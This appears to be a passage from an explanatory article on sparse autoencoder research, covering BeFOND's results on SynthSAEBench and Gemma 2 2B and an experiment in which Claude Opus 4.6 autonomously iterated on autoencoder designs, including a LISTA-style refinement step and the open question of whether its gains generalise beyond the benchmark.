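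On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND learned more accurate directions and detected rare features better than ordinary autoencoders. Its advantage grew with overlap, whereas Matching Pursuit got worse as overlap increased. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND beat every other method in the comparison, including BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether latents can be used to change one attribute without affecting another. BeFOND kept improving as the width increased from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the others mostly levelled off.

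With 524,000 latents, BeFOND needed about 6 million training tokens to match the probing results of published JumpReLU autoencoders trained on 8 billion. It saves less computation than the difference in tokens suggests, because it takes several steps for every input.

These results are the best evidence so far that a one-pass encoder can limit the quality of latents in a language model. But BeFOND also changes how the decoder learns. In ordinary training, a latent's direction changes only on inputs where the latent is active. The decoder therefore learns a feature present in one input in 10,000 roughly a thousand times more slowly than one present in one input in ten. BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that under simplified conditions this makes the decoder learn rare and common features at the same rate.

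This rescaling is part of training and doesn't require a search. Other researchers have applied a related method to TopK autoencoders. Vafaii and colleagues tested the search and the learning rule separately on artificial data, where the interactions between latents became more important as overlap increased. The better search therefore accounts for some of the improvement, at least on that data. It is less clear how much of the improvement on Gemma comes from the search and how much from the learning rule.

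### What Claude changed

A smaller addition to the encoder came from an experiment in automated research. In 2026, Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to improve autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and left it running in a loop. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes the results.

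The best initial autoencoder, a Matryoshka, had an F1 of 0.88. By the next morning Claude had raised this to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, which matches the linear probes trained with labels. The average similarity between latents and true feature directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimates that an autoencoder of this width could reach a similarity of only about 0.87 even if every activation were correct.

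Claude's final version combined five changes:

| Change | Type | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a high k and lower it steadily | training | an option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the intermediate Matryoshka reconstructions from adjusting earlier groups of latents, but let the full reconstruction adjust them all | training | an option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
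| Sort latents by how often they fire before applying the Matryoshka loss | training | Chanin |
| Give slightly more weight to inputs with a large error | training | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Refine the code once before decoding | architecture | Claude, from a 2010 paper on sparse coding |

The last change adapts LISTA, a learned version of ISTA that needs far fewer steps. Claude's version first computes an ordinary BatchTopK code, z₁, from the values p₁ = Wx + b. It then checks what the code fails to explain and corrects the values:

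p₂ = p₁ + 0.3 × W(x − Dz₁)

Here x is the input minus the decoder bias, and BatchTopK selects the final latents from p₂. The correction reuses the existing weights, so the autoencoder gets no larger, but two extra matrix multiplications roughly double the computation for each input.

On the input (3, 4), with encoder rows equal to the decoder directions and no biases, the first pass gives A = 3 and E = 5. If both latents are selected, the reconstruction is (6, 4) and the error is (−3, 0). The correction lowers A, the false activation, by 30 per cent to 2.1 and E, the true one, by 11 per cent to 4.46, so the final selection is more likely to exclude A.

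Four of the five changes affect only training, but Chanin published no breakdown of their contributions, so we can't conclude that training produced most of the improvement. Chanin reports only that the LISTA encoder added a few percentage points and that the extra weight on large errors made very little difference. A run with the four training changes and an ordinary encoder would show how much the refinement step contributes. The linear probes, which are one-pass detectors, had already reached 0.97, so the step may mainly help training find good weights without labels.

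With more than three refinement steps, or with separate weights learned for each step, explained variance rose but the latents matched the true features less well. Matching Pursuit fails in the same way.

Someone else had given the same task to a group of Claude agents and described their method in a comment on the post. The method checks each active latent and switches it off if removing it wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. In the example, removing A makes the reconstruction exact, so the method switches A off immediately. It removed about a third of the active latents and reached an F1 of 0.989, above the linear probes. It needs no retraining, so only the encoder changes, but its developer hadn't tested it on SAEBench.

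Chanin's attempts to reproduce the improvements on language models have been inconclusive. The refinement step seemed to break the autoencoders at its original strength of 0.3, and with a weaker correction Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. Testing one change properly can cost over $1,000 in computation, because SAEBench requires several seeds and several values of L0.

Chanin also suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one benchmark. Fresh samples from the benchmark don't protect against that, because they come from the same features with the same hierarchy and correlations. Chanin therefore planned to build a set of artificial models with different properties and test the changes on all of them.
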